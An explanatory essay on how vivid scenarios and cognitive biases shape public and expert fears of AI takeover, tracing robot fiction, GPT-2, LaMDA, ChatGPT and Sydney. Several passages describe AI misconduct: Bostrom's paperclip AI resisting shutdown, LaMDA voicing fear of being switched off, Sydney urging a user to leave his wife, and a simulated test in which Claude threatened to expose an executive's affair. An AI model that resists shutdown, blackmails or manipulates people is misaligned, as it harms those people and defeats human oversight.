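# Vivid fears of sudden AI upheaval and their effect on public and expert debate

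## How vivid scenarios affect judgments of risk

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could suddenly upend the world became a regular part of public debate in the 2020s. Some people imagine human extinction or a takeover by machines, while others imagine the collapse of work and markets. Companies and politicians have described equally striking futures of cures and wealth. About fifty years before the first popular chatbots, psychologists began studying how such images affect people's judgment, and much of what they found applies to hopes as well as fears.

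A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less, usually because AI speeds up AI research. People who fear a fast takeoff worry that it would leave almost no time to notice and correct a mistake.

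Much of the argument takes the form of scenarios, which are detailed stories of how events could unfold. Unlike a probability forecast, a scenario need not attach a number to an outcome. It can still change how likely a reader thinks the outcome is, especially if it is vivid, meaning concrete, emotionally gripping and easy to picture.

### Ease of imagining

People rarely have statistics for an event that has never happened. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that when a frequency or probability is hard to judge, people often rely instead on how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

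In their best-known demonstration, participants judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text contains twice as many words with K in that position as words that begin with K. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of. Of 152 participants, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appears twice as often in first place as in third.

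The same error turns up in judgments about death. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) describes a study in which people judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up study compared such errors with the deaths that two newspapers chose to report and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, so people had apparently learned their death rates from the news.

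People can't judge the likelihood of an AI takeover by recalling past cases, because there are none. For unique events, Tversky and Kahneman suggested, people build a story that leads from the present to the outcome. They treat the event as nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind, and as probable if one story is particularly compelling. A compelling story may also make it harder to think of others, especially ones with a different ending. Tversky and Kahneman expected the bias to apply to wonderful outcomes too, since people dwell on winning a sweepstakes much as they dwell on a plane crash. These were conjectures, as all ten experiments in the paper concerned things that can be counted, such as letters and word pairs.

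Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining a one-off event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. The good-season group was more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record.

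Carroll's design also tested a rival explanation. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain why a hypothetical event might happen, so they could not tell whether the effect came from the reasons people gave or from imagining the event. Carroll asked some participants to imagine and explain the event, and others only to imagine it. The results were the same for both groups, so imagining the event was enough to produce the effect.

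Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested the idea outside the classroom in 1982. They had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and participants came to believe more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who were asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This is better evidence than a shift on a rating scale because a subscription costs money, but buying cable television is very different from changing one's mind about whether the world will end.

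How easily examples come to mind can affect judgments separately from what the examples contain. In a later experiment, people who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive afterwards rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall twelve occasions when they had not been. Twelve examples are hard to find, and that difficulty affected the ratings more than the examples did. Availability therefore implies that a warning could leave readers less worried than before if they struggle to picture the scenario it describes.

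### Details that make a story seem likelier

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens, so the probability of A and B together is at most the probability of A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982, the psychologists who had proposed the availability heuristic tested for it among professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios at work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers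 would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

Canadian undergraduates made the same mistake about natural disasters. On average, they estimated a 2.2 percent probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1 percent probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. In both cases the added detail supplied a cause, which made the event easier to follow.

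The error can also cost money. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered less for policies that covered more: an average of $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip, including the flights.

Some psychologists dispute how much these experiments reveal about human reasoning. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have argued that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible", and that people who seem to break the rules of probability may be answering a different question. Wording does affect the results. When students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate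 dropped to 25 percent when the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases. They could also point to an earlier experiment with dice, in which 65 percent of players bet on the sequence that was bound to be less likely, even though the word "probability" never appeared and real money was at stake.

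The dispute matters to anyone who reads stories about the future. Counts out of a hundred help people avoid the error, but a scenario presents a chain of causes, the format that produced the error in Istanbul. The forecasters there could not have taken the short version to mean "a break *without* an invasion", because each of them saw only one version.

The two averages from the Istanbul experiment cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have set their figure too high because the story was compelling, or the others may have set theirs too low because they did not think of Poland. The two psychologists accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to assess probability.

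Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole less probable. If a story needs seven steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. Most readers would guess higher, since every step looks likely. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will occur. For seven independent accidents that each have a 10 percent chance, it is about 52 percent.

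Yudkowsky used this second mistake to answer the usual criticism of doom stories. Any particular account of human extinction is a conjunction, and its details make it less probable. But extinction could happen in many ways, including ways nobody has thought of, and a person who rejects one story after another may never add up the probabilities that remain. He noted that reassuring stories have the same fault as alarming ones. Someone who explains that a technology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first and keep it from spreading until a defense is ready has also told a story with several steps, each of which could fail. The same applies to stories in which AI brings abundance.

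### Dread, unfamiliarity and neglected odds

Two dangers with the same death toll can provoke very different reactions. In work that began in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups including students and members of the League of Women Voters to rate 30 hazards on various characteristics. The ratings clustered along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the degree to which people see a hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is the degree to which they see it as new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood.

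Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays also involve radiation, but people rated them more familiar, less dreaded and less risky. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths, almost perfectly predicted the students' and League members' overall judgments of risk. A takeover by superintelligence would presumably score high on both dimensions, since it would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal on a vast scale.

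Dread can still be reasonable. A technology that kills nobody in most years but might one day kill millions is different from one that kills a few hundred people every year, and an annual death count doesn't show the difference. It is also sensible to care about lack of control. Dread becomes a problem when it replaces any estimate of how likely the disaster is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and lose sight of the odds. He called this probability neglect. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. Yudkowsky cites a survey on chlorinated drinking water with a similar result. Researchers raised the stated risk of death about 600-fold,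 and the amount people were willing to pay for protection rose fourfold.

An argument over whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent may therefore have little effect on much of the public, because both sides accept the same scenario and people's emotional response comes mostly from that scenario. As a result, governments may spend heavily on a remote danger because voters can picture it clearly, or refuse to spend on a likely one because nobody can picture it.

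People's feelings about a technology's benefits and its risks also influence each other. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, which Yudkowsky also describes, people who received information that made a technology such as nuclear power look riskier came to see it as less beneficial, although the information had no bearing on its benefits. Information about benefits likewise changed judgments of risk, and the effect was much stronger under time pressure. Someone who hears only about the cures that AI might bring will probably think AI is safer, despite learning nothing about its safety.

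### Why people also underrate catastrophe

Psychologists have documented as many reasons why people fail to take disasters seriously as reasons why they exaggerate them. The research described so far therefore doesn't establish that people are exaggerating the danger from AI.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by repeated multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman found a closely related error when they gave Israeli high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had worked through the first few steps and extrapolated from there, which produces far too low an estimate when each step adds more than the last.

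The idea of a fast takeoff depends on compounding growth, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people without a feel for compounding will dismiss a scenario such as *AI 2027* as unrealistic. It cites research in which difficulty with compounding persisted among highly educated people, even those who knew about the bias. If this is right, readers can reject a detailed scenario for a reason unrelated to its quality.

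Trippenbach and colleagues also invoke terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death provoke deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may play down the reminder, avoid it or reject it. A message that everyone will die would then attract attention but soon be rejected. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for exponential growth bias. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilize the public for AI regulation, and they use the theory to explain why warnings of extinction have not done so. The warnings may have failed for other reasons, including that people heard them and did not believe them.

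People's insensitivity to large numbers is easier to show. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which three groups said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people respond to an image of one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and the number of birds barely affects their offers. Studies of how people value human lives show a similar pattern. A disaster that kills 100 million people does not feel ten times worse than one that kills 10 million.

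Yudkowsky thought that people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly because they associate it with myths, novels and films. He presented this as his own observation and cited no experiment. It suggests that fiction could reduce concern by leading people to treat extinction as a story that requires no action.

Experience also misleads people. Residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When dams and levees stop the small floods, people build on the land, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises. No living person remembers a human extinction, so on this reasoning a long run of harmless technologies leads people to underestimate a dangerous one, though the same history is fair evidence that most new technologies do not destroy the world.

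Even people who notice a danger may wait for someone else to react. In an experiment from the 1960s, smoke came under the door of a room where participants sat. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it. Among those who sat with two people whom the experimenters had secretly told to ignore the smoke, only 10 percent reported it. Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why nobody is acting on an existential risk may likewise be waiting to see how others react.

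Availability and the conjunction fallacy should therefore make catastrophe seem more likely to readers of *AI 2027*, while exponential growth bias should leave them unconcerned. No one has a common scale for comparing these opposing effects, so finding out which happens requires measuring how readers respond.

### *The Day After*

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war become more probable after seeing a film about one, but they offered no data. Ten years later, on November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the misery of the survivors in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film and its reception.

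Almost everyone involved expected the film to have a strong effect. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, got advance copies and organized viewing parties. Conservatives feared that the film would produce hysteria and turn the public against nuclear deterrence. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and members of an anti-nuclear physicians' group cleared their schedules for the next day to see distressed viewers. Overpeck recounts that the hotlines stayed largely quiet. Some viewers were badly upset, but others were bored, and one group of students called the film a "flop". A news program followed two families, one for disarmament and one against. They agreed that the film opposed deterrence, which the first family welcomed and the second called propaganda, and neither family changed its mind.

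In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) reported on random national telephone surveys taken before and after the film on the evening it aired. They also looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found no major shift in views on armaments and nuclear war, and no new movement appeared. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Ronald Reagan, whose arms policy the campaigners had hoped to damage. Overpeck cites two other polls with similar results. In one, support for the freeze stayed level. In the other, more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

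*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports different results for feelings and intentions. The researchers surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war ranked higher among the things on people's minds, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and wanted less to survive one. They had less faith that they could help prevent it, and their emotional reactions had become more passive. Yet they were more likely to say that they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

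These results conflict less than they first appear to. Crossen and colleagues concentrated on opinions about weapons and policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak concentrated on mood, attention and plans, and a film can make people gloomier without changing their opinions on policy. Opinion may also have had little room to move, since support for a freeze was already as high as eight in ten in 1982 polls. In both studies, as in most research on real events, it is hard to isolate the cause of a change. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded appeared in people who had not seen the film. They reasonably attributed this to the publicity around it, but other news during those weeks could also have contributed. Some people who said they intended to join a campaign may also never have done so.

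*The Day After* also did not clearly have the effect that Tversky and Kahneman had described. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fears in the 1980s, found that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film aired. The attention in late 1983 did not make war seem more imminent to the public. Imagining an event for a few minutes in a laboratory can raise its perceived likelihood, but the film's 100 million viewers watched it during a loud political argument, and officials went on air immediately afterwards to reassure them.

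The film has nevertheless gained a reputation for changing history. In *The Day After*, an article for the film's fortieth anniversary, Craig (2023) links it to "Reagan's Reversal", the president's later turn toward easing the conflict with the Soviet Union, and credits it with making the world safer for a time. Trippenbach and colleagues also treat the film as having successfully moved both public opinion and policy. But the study they cite on the film, by Schofield and Pavelchak, measured attitudes and intentions and did not report on government decisions.

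The argument that the film affected policy rests mainly on one viewer, Reagan. He saw it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes more of the entry, in which he concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy. Overpeck notes that Reagan continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe and pushed for faster work on missile defense, and concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on his foreign policy. More than a year passed before the superpowers returned to arms negotiations.

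The film may still have slowly influenced Reagan, since surveys of the public cannot show what he was thinking. But a diary entry and a later change of course do not establish that the film caused the change. The better-supported conclusion is that the film made people think and talk about nuclear war, depressed some of them, and left most opinions about nuclear policy unchanged.

### Explaining a fear and refuting it

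People can misuse this research to dismiss claims about AI that they dislike, calling a warning a conjunction fallacy fed by science fiction or a calm assessment exponential growth bias. Yudkowsky, who later became one of the most prominent people to warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, ended his 2008 chapter with a caution against doing this. He wrote that every uncomfortable truth will seem to match at least one known psychological error. His example was a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilization. A critic may be right to call the book apocalyptic and immature, but one still has to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth.

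He applied the same rule to fast takeoff. How steeply AI capability rises is a technical question, and nobody can answer it by judging the personalities of the people who argue about it. Some people nonetheless found a gradual rise a more grown-up idea than a sudden one.

Yudkowsky had an obvious interest in protecting his own warnings from psychological criticism, but the argument is valid whoever makes it, and it protects optimists too. Psychology still matters when a person believes in a coming catastrophe only because a story about it felt convincing. Learning how easily stories convince people removes that reason, and the person should then go back to not knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, rather than conclude that it will not. If the person has other reasons, such as measurements of what AI systems can do, the psychology does not weaken those reasons.

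Accusing a scenario of the conjunction fallacy is more useful than some other accusations of bias, because the critic has to name the steps that look doubtful, and other people can then check them. Yudkowsky admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed this kind of check. He had once given a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he regarded the statement as "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such precise numbers. That criticism would have been just as valid if the forecast had been cheerful.

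## From robot stories to talking machines

People imagined machines replacing or killing them long before any computer could hold a conversation, so the public already had stories to fit language models into when they arrived. Some of those stories came from plays and films, and others from mathematicians and philosophers who meant them as serious arguments.

### Robots, computers and paperclips

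The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in January 1921. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them around the world. Its director predicts that within ten years they will produce so much that goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work. Robots do take over the work, but governments use them as soldiers, and people stop having children. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek pictured his robots as "biological machines" rather than metal men, and insisted on this in a letter, according to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021).

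*The Terminator* came out in 1984, less than a year after *The Day After*, and combined the robot revolt with nuclear war. In it, a computer network that runs American defenses decides that all people are a threat and tries to exterminate them. The Wire's *Thinking intelligently about machine intelligence* lists it with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix* among the films that spread the fear of a machine takeover, and complains that the crudest ideas about machines have dominated popular discussion.

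The theoretical version is almost as old as the computer industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He was arguing for such a machine rather than warning against it, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building one soon.

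The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the control problem its best-known image. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating anyone, the AI has a reason to acquire all the material it can, including the Earth, because more material means more paperclips. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did.

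These stories give different reasons for fear. Čapek's robots and the computer in *The Terminator* are dangerous because, like people, they resent their masters or defend themselves. Good's machine and Bostrom's paperclip maker are dangerous because of what they can do, and would be just as dangerous without feelings. Pointing out that a chatbot isn't a person is a good answer to the first fear, but it doesn't address the second.

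### Hopes paired with fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. In each pair, whether people stay in control separates the hope from the fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
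| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfills one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power against people |

In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explained that hopes and fears about AI go together because people want it to do things that require human-like qualities, and a machine with those qualities would have enough autonomy to refuse. For example, a robot that can replace a soldier could also choose a different enemy. On this account, someone who advertises AI as a tireless, brilliant employee is also describing abilities that make people fear a takeover.

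Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC then presented these eight narratives to a nationally representative sample of the British public. In *Scary Robots* (2019) they reported that 42 percent of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25 percent thought it meant robots. Most people recognized the narratives. The best known were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only the narratives about easier lives and longer lives made people more excited than concerned.

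The British Science Association had asked the public directly about catastrophe in an earlier survey. In March 2016, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* reported that 36 percent of the British public believed AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. ChatGPT was released more than six years later, so language models cannot have created the fear.

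A survey that describes a takeover and then asks about it may also make the idea seem more common than it is. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 people chosen to match the US population shared their own fears. They mentioned reduced employment 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, and AI gaining consciousness 19 times, so most people do not bring up takeover first, even though the story is familiar.

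### GPT-2: one system, many tasks

On February 14, 2019, the company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Its researchers had trained it to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could also answer questions, summarize articles and translate without separate training for each task, though often badly.

Earlier AI systems that made headlines usually did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue played chess and DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go, and neither gave people in other fields much reason to worry. But when a system picks up several skills from one kind of training, nobody can say in advance which skill will come next. Such a system is also more like the machines in the stories. Čapek's factory sold a universal worker, and Good defined his machine as better than people at everything.

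OpenAI said it withheld the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many headlines reduced these mundane concerns to an AI "too dangerous to release", which sounds like science fiction. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and had made the full model public by November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics called the episode a publicity stunt, while defenders saw it as practice for a time when caution would matter more. Both may be right, since a company can benefit from publicizing a sincere worry about its product.

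The staged release also made progress easy to see, because anyone could compare the small model with the large one and notice that the large one wrote better. Later jumps were much bigger. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 percent. Eric Martínez later argued that GPT-4's true rank was well below the top 10 percent, because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam once. The improvement was still large, and the public learned of it in a single day.

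Some jumps of this kind come partly from how people keep score. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed that a steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p to the tenth power:

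- at p = 0.80, about 11 percent
- at p = 0.95, about 60 percent
- at p = 0.99, about 90 percent

The underlying skill improves gradually while the score rises sharply. But the jump is real for a user who needs the whole answer. A program that works only one time in ten has little practical use, but once it works nine times in ten, it can replace some of a programmer's work. People who watched this happen had some reason to expect more surprises, even if the underlying progress was smooth.

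### LaMDA: language as a sign of mind

In ordinary life, anything that can hold a conversation has a mind, and people quickly apply this rule to computers. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning a person's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

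Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested whether a language model called LaMDA produced hateful language. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient, and he published an edited transcript in which its replies described a deep fear of being switched off, which would be "exactly like death". Google said that its staff had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

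The transcript is weak evidence that LaMDA had a mind. Lemoine had asked it to confirm that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a model trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with such a question. Its training text also included many stories about conscious computers that do not want to die, which models like it could now repeat in the first person. This made the stories more convincing but added no evidence that they were true.

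Few people fully agreed with Lemoine that an AI system was already sentient. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel from its own point of view. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among researchers. The averages were higher, about 16 and 12 percent, because a minority in each group gave large figures. The median estimates that such a system would exist by 2034 were 30 percent among the public and 25 percent among researchers.

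The same survey shows that many people treat skill with words as a sign of subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. Fifty-nine percent of the public also agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46 percent of researchers.

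Someone who holds both beliefs will find a fluent chatbot alarming, because they will take its fluency as a sign of a mind and see that mind as a threat. But the median for present systems is 5 percent, so this reasoning probably explains only a small part of the public's fear. It may explain more later, as more people come to think that machines can feel.

### ChatGPT: anyone can try it

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Before then, most people knew about language models second-hand. British researchers at NatCen date the change in people's relationship with AI to this release, after which people interacted with the technology directly.

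ChatGPT changed access to the technology more than the technology itself. Programmers had been using closely related models for months, but the general public had taken little notice. OpenAI added further training for conversation and a text box that anyone could use. People could now ask about their own work and see an answer in seconds. For a copywriter or a student, that is far more vivid than a newspaper article about a benchmark, and because of the availability heuristic, it should make large changes easier to imagine.

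Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in late 2022, and 52 percent did in the summer of 2023. Access to chatbots can't explain all of this increase, because GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 also came out between the two surveys. Using a chatbot can also calm people, since someone who has seen one cite a book that doesn't exist may find it hard to believe that its successors will take over the world.

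### Sydney: makers who cannot explain

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Some of them discovered that its internal code name was Sydney and that long conversations with it could turn strange. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked with it for about two hours. After he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", it produced fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation. It then wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

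As with Lemoine, the user had prompted part of what the chatbot said. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Within days, the company limited conversations to five exchanges. This was a reasonable way to treat the symptom, but when Roose asked Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, why the chatbot had confessed its love, Scott said he didn't know.

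This answer was honest, but it would have been strange from the maker of almost any other product. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Afterwards they have to investigate what those numbers do, much as biologists investigate a cell. Poor understanding is part of what makes a hazard unfamiliar, and here the manufacturer had confirmed that it did not understand its own product.

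Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about how hard neural networks are to understand. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article about Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who argued in a 26,000-word post that the networks may be easier to read than they look. His example was an artificial neuron that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the network was hopelessly tangled, but he concluded that the neuron detected a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

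A machine is not dangerous merely because people don't understand how it works. Doctors used anesthetics safely for generations without knowing exactly how they worked, because they had long experience with their effects. Lack of understanding is more worrying in systems that change every few months and take on new tasks each time, because past experience is then a less reliable guide to the next version.

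### Why people see minds in machines

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a general three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. They wanted to explain why the same person treats one object as a thing and another as if it were a person, and why some people anthropomorphize more than others.

The first is what they called elicited agent knowledge. People know best what it is like to be human, so they use that knowledge as a starting point for understanding other things. The more human an object looks or acts, the more readily the knowledge comes to mind. The second is effectance motivation, the need to explain and predict what a thing will do. Treating an unpredictable object as if it had wishes gives a person some way to anticipate it. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers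 broke down often were more likely to say that the computers had minds of their own. The last is sociality motivation, the need for company. Lonely people attribute more human qualities to pets and gadgets.

A chatbot triggers all of these. It uses language, behaves in ways its makers cannot always predict, and is available to talk at any hour. Earlier machines usually triggered one or two. A car that won't start, for example, is unpredictable but doesn't use language.

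However, the theory explains why people see a mind in a machine, and a mind need not be frightening. Someone who sees a friend in a chatbot is anthropomorphizing as much as someone who sees a conspirator. Lemoine wanted to protect LaMDA, while Sydney disturbed Roose. To fear a takeover, a person must also believe something about what that mind wants or could do, and robot stories are one source of such beliefs.

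### Does human-like wording cause the fear?

Many critics think the way people write about AI encourages these mistakes. Companies and journalists say that a model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender object to the phrase "runaway model" because it moves responsibility from a company to its product. If they are right, plainer language should change how people see AI and whom they blame.

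Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this at New York University and Boston University in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans without a background in computing, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained. Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube. The articles on each topic came in two versions with the same content, one in human-like language and one in plain language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

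A fifth group of 97 people, the "Doomsday" condition, read articles about the dangers of AI. These included the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks and a report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Another article described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, in a simulated office, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

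The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect)

A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, and 0.1 means the reverse. The method can therefore provide evidence that a treatment did nothing, which an ordinary significance test cannot. By the paper's standard, a factor above 3 in either direction is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and anything weaker is inconclusive.

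Human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two topics, the evidence favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between about 4 and 9, and was inconclusive for the other. The outcomes included fear of losing control, views on whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and blame. Readers of the human-like version were no more inclined to hold the AI responsible for harm or to excuse its developer. This counts against the mechanism that Gebru and Bender describe but doesn't refute it, because the articles were neutral explainers. In a report of an accident, "runaway" would be a claim about what happened as well as a choice of tone.

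The results for language models alone were less decisive, with seven outcomes favoring no effect and six inconclusive. A single sitting also cannot show the effect of years of headlines. Hou and colleagues say small effects could build up over time or matter across a large population.

The Doomsday articles changed readers' opinions on only two of 13 outcomes. Readers' view of AI's effect on society became less positive by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 37). For the other 11 outcomes, the evidence either favored no change or was inconclusive. Readers did not, for instance, become more likely to think that AI would replace workers.

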